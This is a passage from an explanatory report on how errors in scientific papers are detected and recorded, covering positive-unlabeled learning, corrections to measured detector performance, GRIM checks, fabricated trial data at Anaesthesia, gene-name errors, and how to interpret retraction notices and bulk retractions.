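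Without such a measurement, researchers have to make an assumption about how detection works. Bekker and colleagues assume that d(x) depends on only some of the features. If detection depends only on a paper's field and prominence, for instance, researchers can group the papers by field and prominence and treat d as constant in each group. They then need a way to estimate d for each group. An earlier version, *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), requires every group to include some cases whose features make them certain positives. Because the number of groups grows quickly as features are added, Bekker and colleagues recommend an iterative method instead. It starts with a guess at the chance that each unflagged case is positive, fits a classifier and a model of d(x) to those guesses, uses the two models to improve the guesses, and repeats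 until the results settle.

The restriction on features is essential. Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients, half of whom had a disease. Two features determined who had it, two others determined how soon doctors diagnosed it, and half of the sick patients had no diagnosis by the end of the study. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The iterative method scored 0.90, the best possible result in this simulation, when they limited its diagnosis model to the two features that affected diagnosis. When they let the diagnosis model use all four features, the score fell to 0.57. Plain logistic regression, which treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy, scored 0.81. The unrestricted method did worse because it tended to confuse disease with diagnosis, so that its diagnosis model learned who was sick.

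To use this method on papers, someone would have to name features that affect the chance of an error but not the chance of detection. That is difficult because people look for errors where they expect to find them, so almost anything that makes a paper more suspicious also makes people more likely to check it.

The dates of flags may also be informative. Weng and Engelhard treat a late diagnosis as one that the study ended too soon to record, and they compare positive-unlabeled methods with models that also estimate *when* a diagnosis arrives. Dates were worth including only when detection was selective and the features driving it were unknown. Research papers seem to fit this description, and the Retraction Watch database has the dates. But these models need follow-up long enough for new diagnoses to stop appearing, when the remaining patients are presumably healthy. New retractions in a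 group of papers can also stop because people no longer read them.

Two further approaches draw on different information:

- Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use outside estimates of how likely each labelled case was to be positive, given its features. Dividing the chance of a flag by this risk gives d(x). If experts think that papers like a certain retracted one are wrong 40% of the time, and 0.4% of such papers have flags, d is 1%. The experts must not know about the retraction, or they would simply answer 100%. The method still finds the best ranking if their estimates are all too high or too low, as long as they are in the right order.
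- *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* describes a way to sort the known positives into subtypes, estimate the number of hidden cases of each subtype separately, and add up the results. This allows some subtypes to be much easier to detect than others. But every hidden subtype has to appear among the known cases, and if one doesn't, the total often comes out too low. Fabricated data good enough that nobody has ever caught an example would be missing from the total.

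Even the correct value of π doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. In *Scalable Evaluation and Improvement of Document Set Expansion via Neural Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jacovi, Niu and colleagues (2019) gave a neural network 20 biomedical abstracts on a narrow topic and trained it to find more among thousands of candidates. When they gave it the true share of relevant abstracts, it was 84% accurate but scored zero on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It had rejected essentially every candidate, which produces high accuracy when most candidates are irrelevant. When they set the share to 50%, which they knew was wrong, accuracy fell to 62% but F1 rose to 33 out of 100. Wrong papers may also be a small minority, in which case a classifier that labels every paper sound would look accurate for the same reason.

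### False flags

So far every flag has been right, but real correction records also contain false flags, such as mistaken comments. With p for a paper's risk P(y=1 | x), the flag probability becomes

P(s=1 | x) = d·p + q·(1−p) = q + (d−q)·p

If d and q are both constant and d is larger, the ranking is still correct, but the scores now start at q instead of zero. Even a tiny q matters when d is small, because there are usually many more sound papers than wrong ones. In literature A, readers flag 100 of the 5,000 wrong papers. If they also flag one in every 1,000 sound papers, that adds 95 flags, and almost half of all flags are then on sound papers.

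### Correcting a detector's measured performance

False flags and hidden errors also distort the results when a finished detector is tested. In *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, Saunders and Freitas (2022) note that precision and recall measured on positive-unlabeled data show how well a classifier predicts the label, not the true state. They reviewed 51 papers proposing positive-unlabeled methods. In most, researchers tested their methods on fully labelled data after hiding some of the positive labels, so the true answers were available. Five papers reported F1 scores from real positive-unlabeled data without mentioning that the scores were estimates that depend on a constant d.

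Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, worked out how to correct the measurements. Their formulas need two numbers: α, the share of unflagged papers that are wrong, and β, the share of flagged papers that are wrong. Write R and F for the detector's true recall and false-alarm rate, and R′ and F′ for the values measured by treating flagged papers as wrong and unflagged papers as sound. Both measured values are mixtures of the true ones:

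R′ = β·R + (1−β)·F

F′ = α·R + (1−α)·F

Solving the two equations gives

R = [(1−α)·R′ − (1−β)·F′] / (β−α)

F = [β·F′ − α·R′] / (β−α)

The detector in this report's first example had a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose someone tests it on 50 flagged papers, 80% of them wrong, and 1,000 unflagged papers, 10% of them wrong. It marks 25 of the flagged papers and 150 of the unflagged ones as wrong, so R′ is 50% and F′ is 15%. Its measured precision is 25/175, or 14%. The formulas recover the true recall of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%. They also show that 40% of the unflagged papers it marks really are wrong (α·R/F′), although these were all counted as false alarms in the test.

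Jain and colleagues give a similar formula for AUC:

AUC = [AUC′ − (1−(β−α))/2] / (β−α)

The paper illustrates the problem with eight examples. Three are labelled positives, and one of the other five is a hidden positive. Treating all five as negatives gives an AUC of 0.80, while the true value is 0.9375. The paper's formula gives 0.875, which is closer but not exact, because three labelled cases are too few to represent all the positives reliably.

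The correction mainly assumes that flagged errors are typical of all errors, and that any falsely flagged papers are typical of all sound ones. Jain and colleagues tested their formulas on 12 public datasets, choosing the labelled cases at random, so the assumption held by design. The corrected scores were very close to the true ones when they used the real α and β, and nearly as close when they estimated both from the data. The results got worse as the error in β − α grew, because the formulas divide by that difference. In real correction records, flagged errors are probably easier to find than hidden ones. A detector that catches 60% of flagged errors might catch far fewer hidden ones, but its corrected detection rate would still be 60%.

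The correction also depends on α, which the tester can't get from the flags. If the tester in the example believed that 2% of unflagged papers were wrong instead of 10%, the corrected recall would hardly change, at 59%, but the detector's precision on unflagged papers would fall from 40% to about 8%. Most of the same 150 marks would then look like false alarms, and a journal might reasonably decide not to investigate them.

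## Which errors surface and which stay hidden

Flagged errors are not typical of all errors. Anyone can spot some mistakes by reading the paper carefully, but others can't be found without files that the authors never released. The table sorts errors by what a checker needs to find them.

| What the checker needs | An error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The paper and its published files | An average that the stated number of answers can't produce |
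| Other papers | A graph copied from an earlier study |
| The raw data | Blocks of patient records pasted in twice |
| The code | A formula that averages the wrong cells |
| A new experiment | A treatment that seemed to work by chance |
| Knowledge of what the authors left out | Nineteen outcomes that nobody reported |

Roughly speaking, fewer people can do the check at each step down the table, so the detection probability d tends to fall as well.

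### The paper alone

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, propose a routine check for impossible averages, like the earlier 3.47 from 20 whole-number answers. In their invented example, 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly on a whole-number scale, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. No set of answers can give that mean, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21.

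The test catches fewer typing mistakes as the sample grows. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with randomly mistyped decimals has a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more practically every two-decimal mean passes, mistyped or not.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. In 36 of these, at least one mean appeared impossible. They requested the data behind the 21 worst cases and received it for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors, often a misstated sample size. A published correction to one of them had left most of its problems in place.

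GRIM can also flag possible means as impossible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each person's score as one whole-number rating and flagged several means as impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which allows finer decimals. On that basis, some of the flagged means were possible.

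In mathematics, most of the argument is in the paper itself. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a co-author had noticed the same faulty proof a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez says journals rarely publish corrections and experts know of many mistakes nobody has written down. In terms of the four steps to a flag, someone has looked and found these errors, but nobody has reported them.

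Some errors are so regular that a script can search for them in every paper. Excel converts gene names such as SEPT1 and MARCH1 into dates without warning. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020 and found 11,117 with gene lists in Excel files. The script flagged possible errors in 3,470 of these. The team opened every flagged file and confirmed errors in 3,436 articles, or 30.9% of those with gene lists. The script's precision was 99%, but its recall is unknown, and it probably missed lists that ran across a row instead of down a column.

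An earlier scan, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, had publicised the problem in 2016 by reporting errors in 19.6% of papers with such lists, but the yearly share in the newer scan stayed between 28% and 33%. Geneticists then began renaming the affected human genes (SEPT1 became SEPTIN1), yet *Gene Updater* reports date errors in 28 of 81 gene files published in June 2022. Microsoft did not make a setting to turn off the conversion widely available until October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023).

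Abeysooriya and colleagues listed the affected articles in a supplementary file to their paper. The Retraction Watch database doesn't include that list. Journals may also see little reason to issue corrections, since some people argue that a garbled gene name rarely affects a paper's conclusions.

### Other papers

A copied graph looks normal until someone compares it with the original. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, describes a submitted trial with data and graphs taken from a published paper. Software makes this comparison easy for text. The editor of *Anaesthesia* told Retraction Watch in 2017 that the journal received many plagiarised submissions every week and rejected them immediately, so they never needed a retraction. Audits of duplicated images, which a later section covers, often rely on similar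 comparisons.

The checker needs to have both papers. Three trials submitted by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age or weight changed, and Carlisle noticed only when he reviewed their data side by side. He says anaesthesia journals have no official forum for sharing such findings, so authors can send a rejected trial to another journal whose editors know nothing about it.

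### The raw data

A paper typically gives about ten averages for the patients at the start of a trial. The spreadsheet behind it can hold thousands of values, and fabrication may leave patterns in them. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor of *Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He had individual patient records for 153 of them.

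He counted data as false if he found copied material, repeated blocks of values, impossible values or incorrect calculations, so the category includes honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought that discovering its false data after publication would have led to retraction.

| | With patient records | Without patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
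| Zombie | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle had edited one of the "zombie" trials himself, through five revisions, without noticing anything wrong. The journal published it in March 2019 and asked for the patient records the same month. The spreadsheet had 536 rows, and when Carlisle sorted them by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole segments. He spent more than 24 hours on that trial.

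Carlisle also checked whether the groups in each trial were suspiciously similar or different before treatment, using a test that needs only the published averages. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 looked unremarkable on this test. He had earlier applied it to 5,087 published trials, and it flagged only about 1.6% of those without a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

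Few of these problems are publicly recorded. Journals later published 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 zombies. *Anaesthesia* published one of those zombies and issued a statement of concern about it, but more than a year after the journal requested an investigation, the authors' institution had still not finished it. The BMJ's *Time to assume that health research is fraudulent until proven otherwise?* (2021) contrasts Carlisle's figures with the 0.04% of biomedical studies that journals have retracted. Zombies made up 8% of all 526 trials, 200 times the retraction rate, although Carlisle was counting submissions, many of which reviewers reject.

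### Did suspicion inflate Carlisle's figures?

In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) correctly calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for records only when a trial looked suspicious, and he had records for 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began asking routinely, but mainly for trials from seven countries that submitted many, and he had records for 137 of the next 212. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate for trials in general.

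The objection does much less damage to the claim that patient records expose errors. If suspicion explained the result, the share of false data should have dropped sharply once requests became routine. It only went from 8 of 16 to 59 of 137, or from 50% to 43%. Comparing trials from the same country also removes much of the selection:

| Country | False data, no records, before March 2019 | False data, with records, after March 2019 |
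|---|---|---|
| China | 0 of 39 | 22 of 48 |
| South Korea | 1 of 59 | 5 of 20 |
| India | 1 of 27 | 7 of 13 |
| Egypt | 3 of 22 | 7 of 7 |
| Japan | 0 of 19 | 2 of 11 |

The first column leaves out trials that Carlisle found suspicious enough to request records for. Adding them back changes little for China, where he found false data in 4 of 47 earlier trials. If the earlier Chinese trials were as bad as the later ones, about 18 of the 39 without records contained false data, and he detected none of them. (Carlisle's full country table adds up to 75 trials with false data, while the text says 73. Anyone can find that discrepancy from the paper alone.)

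Carlisle was the only assessor, and he knew where each trial came from. He wonders whether this biased him against submissions from China and Egypt, and Ioannidis notes that nobody measured whether a second assessor would have agreed. Carlisle may also have missed some false data, since he sometimes found it only on a second or third look. Ioannidis thinks he caught mainly clumsy fabrication, and adds that even a clean spreadsheet can't show whether trial staff really assigned patients at random.

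Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later trials. The journal had patient records for all 35 trials it had judged bad enough to retract. Readers of the published versions would rarely have had those records, because 175 of the 209 manuscripts offered no access to data.

Editors are in a better position to ask for data. In 2023 and 2024, *Anaesthesia* requested records for trials it sent to reviewers, and *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that 59 of 68 groups of authors supplied them. Six groups found errors in their own manuscripts as soon as they got the request. *Can I trust this paper?* reports that T. Miyakawa, the editor of another journal, asked for the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. Authors withdrew 21, and the journal rejected 19 more because the data were insufficient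 or didn't match the paper. Problems that editors catch at this stage usually aren't made public, even if the authors then publish elsewhere.

### Code and new experiments

Raw data can show that a published number is wrong without showing why. In one case the cause was visible because the author sent Brown and Heathers a spreadsheet that still contained its formulas. A formula had selected the wrong cells, at one point counting the first group's mean and standard deviation as two more answers from the second group. The author promised a correction. In a more complicated analysis, even someone who has the data can miss a mistake like this, because papers rarely describe every step. None of the 209 *Anaesthesia* manuscripts offered code, and only 24 of the 68 later groups clearly supplied it on request. Because so few people can check the code, hardly any coding errors are likely to be reported.

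Some wrong claims come from honest data and correct code. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. About 45 of the 900 useless treatments will look effective by chance. Rerunning the analyses in those 45 papers would only confirm the published numbers. Showing that a treatment doesn't work would take a new trial, which may cost as much as the first. The new result would normally appear in a separate paper, and the journal would have no obvious reason to retract the original, so correction records contain few errors of this kind.

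### What the authors left out

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because the checker has to know about something the paper left out. Suppose a team measures 20 independent outcomes of a useless treatment. The chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team reports only that outcome and shares only the data and code behind it, the paper passes every check except a new trial. The new trial would probably find no effect, but it couldn't show that the team had measured 19 other outcomes.

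Researchers who preregister a study publish their planned outcomes and analyses before they start, so a checker can compare the plan with the paper. Bramley and colleagues found that 93% of the 209 trials had a registration, but only 79% had adequately registered their main outcome, 48% their secondary outcomes and 5% their analysis. For nearly all the others, the registration didn't describe the analysis in enough detail to compare it with the paper. If a reader finds no departure from the planned analysis in one of those trials, that isn't evidence that the researchers followed their plan.

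Omissions can be visible across many papers. Bramley and colleagues found far fewer main results just above the significance threshold than just below it, which suggests that some authors tried several analyses or outcomes and reported the one that worked. But this gap can't be used to identify which papers are affected. The COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals individually and found that they had added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without disclosing it, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

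Such mismatches seldom lead to action by themselves. *Anaesthesia*'s investigators never classed a trial as a concern solely because it differed from its registration or protocol. AI systems can't yet replace a registered plan. In one test, described in a later section, none of the systems caught the omissions researchers had planted.

### New tools and old errors

Errors become more likely to be found when someone invents a better check. Imagine a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them wrong. Readers flag two of the wrong ones each year, so after ten years 980 errors remain unflagged. In the eleventh year, someone checks the whole archive, including that year's papers, with a new tool that catches half of all errors, and flags jump from two to 540. The year after, the tool has only new papers to check, and flags drop to 50. A graph of flags per year would appear to show a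 crisis followed by a recovery, even though the error rate never changed.

Similarly, at *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials submitted before March 2019 and in 29% of those submitted afterwards, but the submission date made no clear difference once he allowed for whether he had patient records. The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% between the two gene-name scans is also partly due to the tool. Abeysooriya and colleagues' script recognised dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, which the earlier script had missed, and their scan covered a wider range of journals.

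AI systems can now search whole archives for errors. *From Euler to Today* (2025) describes a scan of more than 37,000 mathematics papers on arXiv that reported errors in seven works by Leonhard Euler, who died in 1783. If those reports are right, the errors are over 240 years old but would be counted as newly flagged in 2025. The paper's own abstract contains an error, because it calls category theory's 6.1% the lowest error rate just after giving 3.6% for geometric topology.

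Checks that once needed a specialist are also getting easier. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single call to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors that people had already found in 26 papers. Errors that nobody has found may be harder to detect.

Running the same check on old and new papers distinguishes a rise in errors from better detection. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker on papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes they reviewed. A change of tool can't explain the increase, although longer papers might.

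Authors can also adapt to a tool. When Carlisle published his test of baseline averages in 2017, an accompanying editorial warned that dishonest authors could quite easily produce data that would pass it. The journal's editor replied that plagiarism software is freely available too and still catches people. If the warning is right, the test will work better on papers written before 2017 than on later ones, so fraud will seem rarer in the later papers than it is.

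## What a retraction or correction establishes

A retraction notice does not always cast doubt on a paper's results, as three cases listed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) show. A Canadian physiology group found a contaminant in its chemical standards after publishing 15 papers and promptly asked the journals to retract them. Those notices did cast doubt on the results. In another case, a publisher printed a whole issue of a biology journal under another journal's name, then retracted all 49 articles. If the error rate π counts false findings, the retractions wrongly mark these articles as errors unless they have some other fault. By 2011 journals had also retracted 88 papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, because no ethics board had approved the research. That reason leaves open whether his findings were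 true.

### What each reason implies

*Retractions in Rheumatology* (Vettori and Iudici, 2026) compares the reasons listed in the Retraction Watch database for 381 retracted rheumatology papers with those for 15,308 retracted papers from the rest of medicine. The shares below come from the paper's counts for the rest of medicine and add up to more than 100% because a retraction can have several reasons.

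| Stated reason | Share | What it implies about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | 23% | The paper gives no evidence for it, though it could still be true |
| Honest error | 13% | Whatever depends on the error is unreliable, but the rest may stand |
| Plagiarism | 15% | Little, since copied work can be accurate |
| Duplicate publication | 20% | Nothing about its truth, but the second paper isn't independent evidence |
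| Authorship dispute | 13% | Usually nothing |
| Missing or withdrawn consent | 15% | Nothing directly |
| Compromised peer review | 30% | No independent expert may have assessed it |
| Publisher error | Not counted | Usually nothing |
| Legal threat | Not counted | Nothing without knowing what the complaint was |

Papers with compromised peer review deserve more suspicion than the table suggests. They often involve paper mills, which sell fabricated manuscripts, so many of these papers probably contain invented data as well.

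Vettori and Iudici attribute 75.3% of the rheumatology retractions to misconduct and 14.9% to error without misconduct. Their figures for the rest of medicine are 77.5% and 13.1%, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The medical percentages leave out 495 papers that fit none of the categories. Including them lowers the misconduct share to 75.0%, almost the same as in rheumatology.

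"Misconduct" here includes missing consent and authorship disputes, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of these findings were false. Only 25% of the rheumatology papers had fabricated data as a reason, though another third had unspecified misconduct, which may include some fabrication. The 15% in the error category may not be all the papers that contained mistakes, because Vettori and Iudici put a paper there only if it had no misconduct. Errors of some kind are among the reasons for 70% of the rheumatology papers.

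Grieneisen and Zhang used different categories for retractions up to 2011. Of 3,631 papers with a stated reason, 42% were retracted for questionable data or interpretations, 47% for publishing misconduct such as plagiarism or duplication, and 9% because of a publisher's mistake. If the retraction notices are complete and correct, β, the share of flagged papers that are wrong, would be about 42%. But an editor who retracts a paper for plagiarism has no need to check its data, so Grieneisen and Zhang go too far when they conclude that most retracted articles do not contain flawed data. They are treating the absence of a reported flaw as evidence of sound data, the same inference people make about unflagged papers.

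### Error or fraud?

Researchers have disagreed about how many retractions are due to honest mistakes. Nath and colleagues (2006) attributed 61.8% of 395 retractions to unintentional error and 27.1% to misconduct, according to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers in PubMed and attributed 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. They explained the difference by arguing that vague or misleading retraction notices had hidden much of the fraud, according to *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals*.

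*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013), a follow-up by the same three researchers, describes their method. They consulted US government misconduct investigations, Retraction Watch and newspapers as well as the retraction notices, so a paper could count as fraud even if its notice mentioned only an error.

Definitions may explain part of the reversal. The 67.4% includes duplicate publication and plagiarism, while fraud or suspected fraud alone accounts for 43.4%, or 889 papers. But outside sources probably made a real difference too. Grieneisen and Zhang, who accepted the reasons given in retraction notices, found only 725 retractions for research misconduct across all fields, fewer than Steen and colleagues found in biomedicine alone. The comparison is imperfect because Steen and colleagues searched about eight months later and 192 of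 their 889 cases were only "possible" misconduct.

The reason given for a retraction can depend on the source. Grieneisen and Zhang attribute the retractions of Boldt's papers to missing ethics approval, while Steen and colleagues count 69 of them as fraud. Outside sources are also biased, because journalists and government investigators mostly pursue prominent cases. An obscure fraud may therefore still count as an error if its retraction notice doesn't mention misconduct.

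### When a publisher retracts thousands at once

By 2018, the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, had retracted more than 7,300 conference papers, about 40% of the Retraction Watch database at the time (*Tech society retracts 29 articles, ousts three editors*, Retraction Watch, 2018). IEEE staff had noticed thousands of abstracts in the back catalogue that "did not meet our guidelines", but a spokesperson wouldn't say how they noticed them.

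People who analyse such a batch of retractions without knowing its history can easily misread it. One conference paper concluded that knowledge management had the most retracted articles of any field it studied, mainly for plagiarism. RealKM's *Critical Eye* confirmed the count but found that the IEEE's notice didn't mention plagiarism.

A batch of retractions also distorts trends. In Crossref's copy of the data, the number of business and technology subject labels on retracted papers rises from 162 in 2008 to 4,930 in 2010, then falls to 193 in 2012. Grieneisen and Zhang found only 591 retractions across all fields for 2010. Some papers have more than one label, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Grieneisen and Zhang searched the IEEE's library with four queries, none of which returned more than 443 records, so they probably missed most of the batch.

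Hindawi's clean-up had a similar effect on recent data. Hindawi and the IEEE together account for 47% of the 46,087 retractions that Oppenlaender analysed. The ten publishers cited problems with results or conclusions for 39% of their retractions overall, but the share was 92% for Hindawi and about 22% for the other nine combined.

One solution is to exclude bulk retractions. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) excludes all of them, including more than 1,200 abstracts from a single 2011 conference. This stops one decision from dominating the results, but it also removes many papers that were probably fake. For most purposes it seems better to keep the papers and record which batch each belongs to. An analyst can then treat a batch as one investigation instead of thousands of independent judgements.

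### Vague notices and silent changes

Many retraction notices don't give a usable reason. The database lists 9,526 of the IEEE's 10,094 retractions (94%) as having limited or no information. Across computer science, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found little or no explanation for about 56% of retracted papers. When Inside Higher Ed asked the IEEE whether the papers in one batch had known flaws or had only been through compromised peer review, the IEEE declined to answer.

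A stated reason for a retraction can be almost as uninformative as no reason. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* (Yanes, Ajabshir and colleagues, 2025) put 90.4% of 292 retracted urology papers under a single heading, discrepancies in the availability of data and the research described. That heading could cover either invented patients or a missing spreadsheet.

Lists of retractions leave out many corrections to the literature. PubMed had 1,391 articles marked "corrected and republished" in 2012, and Grieneisen and Zhang found only seven of the flawed originals among their 4,449 retractions. They also point out that some errata replace seriously wrong data or figures without using the word "retract". A correction can therefore establish more about a finding than a retraction does, because an erratum that withdraws the key figure undermines the paper's claim and a retraction over a disputed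 author list does not.

Oppenlaender suspects that ACM's non-public archive contains some removed papers that no database lists. ACM's director of publications disputes this in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026), saying that a removed article would still have a public citation page with a notice of removal.

Even public retractions don't reach every database. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, combined Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into a list of 49,924 items that at least one of them marked as retracted. All four marked only 3%, partly because they cover different publications. A better measure of disagreement is the 21% of items that one database marked as retracted and another listed without a mark. Scopus had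 no mark on 32% of the items it covered from the list.

Schneider and colleagues also checked 201 items by hand and found that only 57% were retracted papers, while 29% were retraction notices. Anyone who downloads such a list as a set of bad papers will therefore also collect many valid retraction notices. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a follow-up with 11 databases, also found low agreement among them.

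### A few sources of many flags

Retractions are concentrated in certain countries, publishers, fields and authors. At the ten publishers Oppenlaender studied, authors in China contributed to 64.8% of the retractions but only 16.5% of the publications. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) finds that rates range across fields from 3.49 to 33.97 retractions per 10,000 publications. The rate is highest in electrical engineering and computer science, at about ten times the rate in physics. By contrast, Grieneisen and Zhang found engineering under-represented among retractions in 2011. Journal prestige may also matter, as a later section discusses.

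Removing two publishers, one year or two authors can change these figures a lot:

| Measure | All retractions | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of retractions divided by its share of publications, ten publishers | 3.9 | 2.9 without Hindawi and the IEEE |
| China's share of rheumatology retractions | 51% | 37% without 2023 |
| Retractions per 1,000 papers, *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* | 17.7 | 6.7 without Boldt and Fujii |
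| Retractions per 1,000 papers, *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* | 17.4 | 0 without Boldt and Fujii |

In rheumatology, 105 of the 381 retractions came in 2023. Of those 105 papers, 92 were from China and Hindawi published 74. The anaesthesia figures come from *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* (Nagella and Madhugiri, 2020), which covers ten years of retractions. Yoshitaka Fujii wrote 34 of the Canadian journal's 39 retracted papers, and Boldt wrote the other five. A classifier trained on such a journal's retractions could learn to recognise two people's writing and topics while learning very little about fraud in anaesthesia.

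### More problems or more investigation?

A high retraction rate can mean that a group publishes more bad papers or that someone has investigated it more thoroughly. Investigation clearly raised Hindawi's rate. Hindawi had already published thousands of the papers when Wiley began retracting them in bulk, so retractions increased without any change in those papers. The clean-up found real problems, but a retraction rate 80 times Elsevier's doesn't establish that Hindawi was 80 times worse, because nobody has examined Elsevier's papers in the same way.

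Oppenlaender compares two similar publishers, the IEEE and ACM. Both are professional societies that publish mainly conference papers in overlapping fields. In 2019 the IEEE announced a proactive search for bad papers, and its retractions surged in the following years. ACM has 354 recorded retractions, 347 of them from one quarter of 2021, when it retracted two sets of conference proceedings over compromised peer review. None of the 354 was for plagiarism. ACM's authors might be unusually honest, but Oppenlaender thinks its "extremely high" threshold for retraction is a likelier explanation, which seems right given that ACM has more than 600,000 publications.

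Once investigators catch someone committing fraud, they have a reason to check everything that person has published. Steen and colleagues looked at 241 papers that journals retracted for fraud or suspected fraud at least five years after publication. Only 25 were by authors with a single retraction. Authors who cheat only once may be rare, or an old fake may be unlikely to be discovered unless its author is already under suspicion. If the second explanation is right, the chance of detection is high for a known fraudster's other papers and very low for an isolated fake.

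For China, it is harder to separate the effects of author behaviour from those of publishers' scrutiny. Chinese authors are over-represented at all ten publishers, including Elsevier, where the ratio is 1.9, so the two big clean-ups can't be the whole explanation. Oppenlaender points to pressure to publish and to paper mills. But the ratio varies widely between publishers, reaching 6.8 at SAGE. Paper mills may target some publishers more than others, or some publishers may look harder for them. In urology, an earlier study counted 45 retractions from the United States and 41 from China for 1999 to 2018, while Yanes and colleagues counted 12 and 247 for 2014 to 2024. Author behaviour may have changed over that time, but publishers' willingness to investigate paper mills also changed.

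Steen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations for the overall rise in retractions by measuring how long retractions took. Papers published up to 2002 were retracted after an average of 50 months, and later ones after 24. That suggests faster detection, but they acknowledge that slow retractions of the later papers hadn't happened yet when they collected the data in 2012. Their other evidence is better. Journals had begun retracting papers for offences such as plagiarism and duplication, which are not among the reasons given for retracting the oldest papers. Authors with only one retraction had also become a larger share of the total, which fits the idea that more people were publishing flawed work. Steen and colleagues conclude that both authors and journals had changed.

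### What to record about each flag

A single "retracted" column loses most of this information. As Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues did by dropping retractions clearly not due to author error, a careful user can recode the records before analysing them. Reading every notice takes time, though a later section describes an attempt to have AI code 16,663 of them. Four things matter most:

- **The reason.** "Not stated" needs its own value, because treating it as either error or misconduct would turn the IEEE's 9,526 uninformative notices into evidence of something nobody has reported.
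- **The claim affected.** About 3% of the notices that Grieneisen and Zhang read withdrew only part of a paper, such as one figure. The remaining claims may be sound, but the notice doesn't verify them.
- **Who established the problem.** Among notices that named anyone responsible, 56% mentioned the authors and 10% an investigation by their institution. Authors who report a contaminated chemical have direct knowledge of what went wrong. A publisher that retracts a whole conference may know very little about any single paper in it.
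- **The dates.** The publication date shows how long people had to find a problem, and the notice date helps to identify batches. Later notices matter too, since journals sometimes reverse a retraction. Elsevier issued 86 of the 98 reinstatements in Oppenlaender's data.

For the Canadian physiology papers, the entry would list a contaminated chemical, the results that depended on it, the authors, and the year, 1993 or 1994. For most of the IEEE's conference papers, a user could fill in only the publisher and the dates, and would have to mark the truth of the findings as unknown.

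## Measuring how much scrutiny a paper has received

The strength of a paper's clean record as evidence that it is correct depends largely on whether anyone has checked it. A retraction notice, however vague, shows that somebody examined something, but the absence of a notice doesn't show whether anyone has checked the paper.

We can measure the scrutiny a claim in a paper has received, for one kind of error, as the probability that someone would have found such an error by now if the claim contained one. This probability covers only looking and finding, the first two of the four steps to a flag, so a claim can have received plenty of scrutiny and still have a low detection probability d.

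Scrutiny should be measured for each claim rather than for a whole paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician on the social network Mathstodon, received a manuscript with a counterexample to a lemma in a paper they had co-written. The lemma was wrong, but the theorem it led up to didn't need it. The critic, who may have been using AI, had missed a more basic mistake earlier in the paper, an incorrect description of a definition that all the later results rely on. The referee had apparently missed it too. A "checked" label on the paper would have been accurate only for the lemma.

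### Citations and downloads

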